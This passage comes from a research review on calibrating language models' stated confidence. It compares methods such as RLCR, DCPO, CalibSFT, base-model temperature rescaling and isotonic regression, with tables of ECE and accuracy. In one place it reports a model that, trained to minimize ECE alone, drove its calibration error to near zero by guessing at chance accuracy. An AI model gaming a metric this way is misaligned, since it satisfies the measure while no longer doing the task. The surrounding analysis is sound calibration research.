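| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The training on correctness in the second row used no raters or reward model and did not reward high stated confidence. Yet on the other sets of questions, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 while accuracy hardly changed. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence rose from about 93% to nearly 100%. Stated confidence can therefore become inflated even when training does not reward it.

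RLCR's success is less informative about the cause because the method changes both the reward and the prompt, which tells the model to reason about its uncertainty. Adding that instruction to the correctness-only model lowered its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34, and removing the uncertainty reasoning from RLCR raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09. Training clearly mattered more than the prompt. But only the RLCR model stated its confidence during training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring rule. Training a second model in the same format, but rewarding only correctness, could isolate that effect.

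### What do these rewards cost?

The ECE of 0.21 on other questions is still high. In the math experiments, Damani and colleagues also tried briefly fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of careful reasoning about uncertainty before RLCR. This extra step lowered the ECE on other subjects from 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

The evidence that RLCR itself generally makes models less accurate is weak. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report a loss of accuracy in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, Qwen3 8B got 32.8% right after RLCR and 40.0% after standard GRPO, but the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. RLCR did better than GRPO on three easier sets and trailed it by less than one point over all five. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large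 Reasoning Models* found RLCR slightly more accurate than correctness-only training on math, at 65.3% against 64.2%.

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect a conflict. If more confident answers are right more often, a training step that makes right answers more common also raises confidence, but an overconfident model needs its confidence lowered. They do not account for higher accuracy itself closing part of the gap between confidence and accuracy. Their argument is also compatible with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best possible final model and not the individual training steps toward it.

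Their solution, DCPO, applies one reward to the tokens of the reasoning and answer and another to the tokens of the stated confidence. Averaged over the five sets, accuracy was 60.8% and the ECE was 0.128. Mixing the two rewards again lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised the ECE to 0.258. This comparison changes only whether the rewards are mixed, so it is better evidence of interference than the AIME result.

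A scoring rule can also fail because the model rarely states the right confidence values during training. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that, in three models before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 50%. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens only what the model writes during training. The paper proves that the strength of this effect on each confidence value is proportional to how often the model states it. After RLCR, Qwen3 8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

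If retraining with a better reward fails to fix miscalibration, the original reward may still be the cause. It could have taught the model to say "95%" so consistently that the model rarely gives other confidence levels for the better reward to reinforce.

The paper's remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning on its own answers, with new confidence labels spread evenly over the scale. Each label is the average of the share of 50 attempts at the question that were right and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Adding this step before RLCR lowered its ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on math and from 0.312 to 0.182 on general questions. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning was less successful on general questions, where it lowered the original model's ECE from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612.

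Ma and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from another failed repair. They trained a small classifier to predict correctness from the statistics of the tokens a GRPO model had written. Its average AUROC was only 0.575, which they took as a sign that reinforcement learning had distorted the model's internal representation. But the same model's token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.749 without any classifier, so the information was available and the classifier failed to use it.

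### Fine-tuning after preference training

Developers often have only the finished model, so they need repairs that don't repeat preference training. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* fine-tuned four preference-trained models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using the logarithmic score on the correct option. It compared this calibration-aware fine-tuning with a fitted temperature. The table gives the ECE on new questions from the same sources and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions:

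| Model | Same sources: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning | ARC-Challenge: original | Temperature | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Fine-tuning was better for all four models on familiar sources, but for only two of them on ARC-Challenge. It also slightly improved accuracy, which adjusting the temperature can't do.

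The paper attributes the original miscalibration to preference collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on one option. The repair doesn't test that explanation, because the logarithmic score penalizes overconfidence from any source and had the same effect in the experiment where supervised fine-tuning followed reinforcement learning.

When the researchers trained a model to minimize ECE alone, it reached an ECE near zero by guessing, with 25% accuracy on four-option questions. They also argue that above a certain accuracy, no model can be perfectly calibrated. If such a limit exists, it can apply only to what the network learns to output, because reporting the model's overall accuracy as the confidence in every answer brings ECE to zero without changing the answers.

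### Rescaling without an answer key

Fitting a temperature normally requires questions with known answers. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities closest to the base model's, using only questions where both models prefer the same option.

Questions on which the two models disagree would distort the temperature fit. Suppose that on a four-option question, the base model gives option A 60% and option B 15%, while the chat model gives B 95%. Raising the chat model's temperature lowers B's probability toward 25% but never below it, so the best temperature for this question is infinite. The base model's 15% is also weak evidence of the chat model's chance of being right, since post-training may have corrected the base model's mistake.

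With disagreements excluded, the method lowered Gemma 3 12B's average ECE on MMLU from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted to a small set of known answers reached 0.097. The method also worked after each stage of Tülu 3's training, here on medical exam questions:

| Stage | Original ECE | ECE after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.149 | 0.046 |
| DPO | 0.251 | 0.054 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.252 | 0.060 |

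In the first column, most of the added error appears after DPO, which is evidence about how the stages contribute. The second column doesn't help separate the stages, because the repair worked about equally well whichever one came last. It even lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to 0.070 with another company's base model as the guide. Like BaseCal, the method can work without revealing the cause.

### Calibrated but uninformative

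Isotonic regression is a more flexible form of rescaling. It fits a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, and the only condition is that the curve never falls. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, applied it to five models on SimpleQA, and the ECE fell from 0.61–0.89 to 0.015–0.060.

They also measured whether the new confidence would help someone decide when to use an answer. Their Behavioral Alignment Score models users who accept an answer only if its confidence s is at least t. An accepted wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, the penalty that Kalai and colleagues proposed, and rejecting every answer scores zero. Averaged over all values of t, a right answer is worth s and a wrong one s + ln(1 − s).

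The last column of the table below is calculated from each model's accuracy on SimpleQA. It shows the score the model would get if it stated that accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Score before | Score after | Score for stating overall accuracy every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.886 | 0.036 | −3.86 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0.642 | 0.060 | −0.66 | 0.000 | 0.008 |
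| Grok-3 Mini | 0.607 | 0.017 | −0.88 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.681 | 0.015 | −2.97 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Phi-4 | 0.841 | 0.018 | −3.63 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

Isotonic regression removed the harm that overconfidence would have done, but the recalibrated confidence was about as useful as giving every answer the same number. Llama 3.3 70B was right 19% of the time, so confidence that perfectly separated its right answers from its wrong ones would have scored 0.19, while its recalibrated confidence scored 0.024. Isotonic regression, like other rescaling, can't add discrimination that the stated confidence lacked.

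Llama's score also rose, from −2.97 to −0.25 with no rescaling, when Wu and colleagues asked it for three candidate answers with a probability for each. This shows that stated confidence depends on the format of the request, as well as on whether an answer is presented as the user's. It doesn't show that the format caused the overconfidence, because dividing probability among three candidates would lower any model's confidence.

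A curve fitted to one subject can also make calibration worse in another. Llama's stated confidence averaged about 87% on SimpleQA. On MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, it averaged between 80% and 88%, and 84% of the answers were right. A curve that lowered 87% to 19% would roughly match Llama's accuracy on SimpleQA but would make it severely underconfident on MedQA.

These figures are also evidence against the simplest version of a reward for confidence, in which training raises every stated confidence by the same amount. The gap was 68 points on SimpleQA and less than 4 on MedQA. The questions differ in format as well as subject, but the results look more like those of a model that states nearly the same confidence on easy and hard questions.
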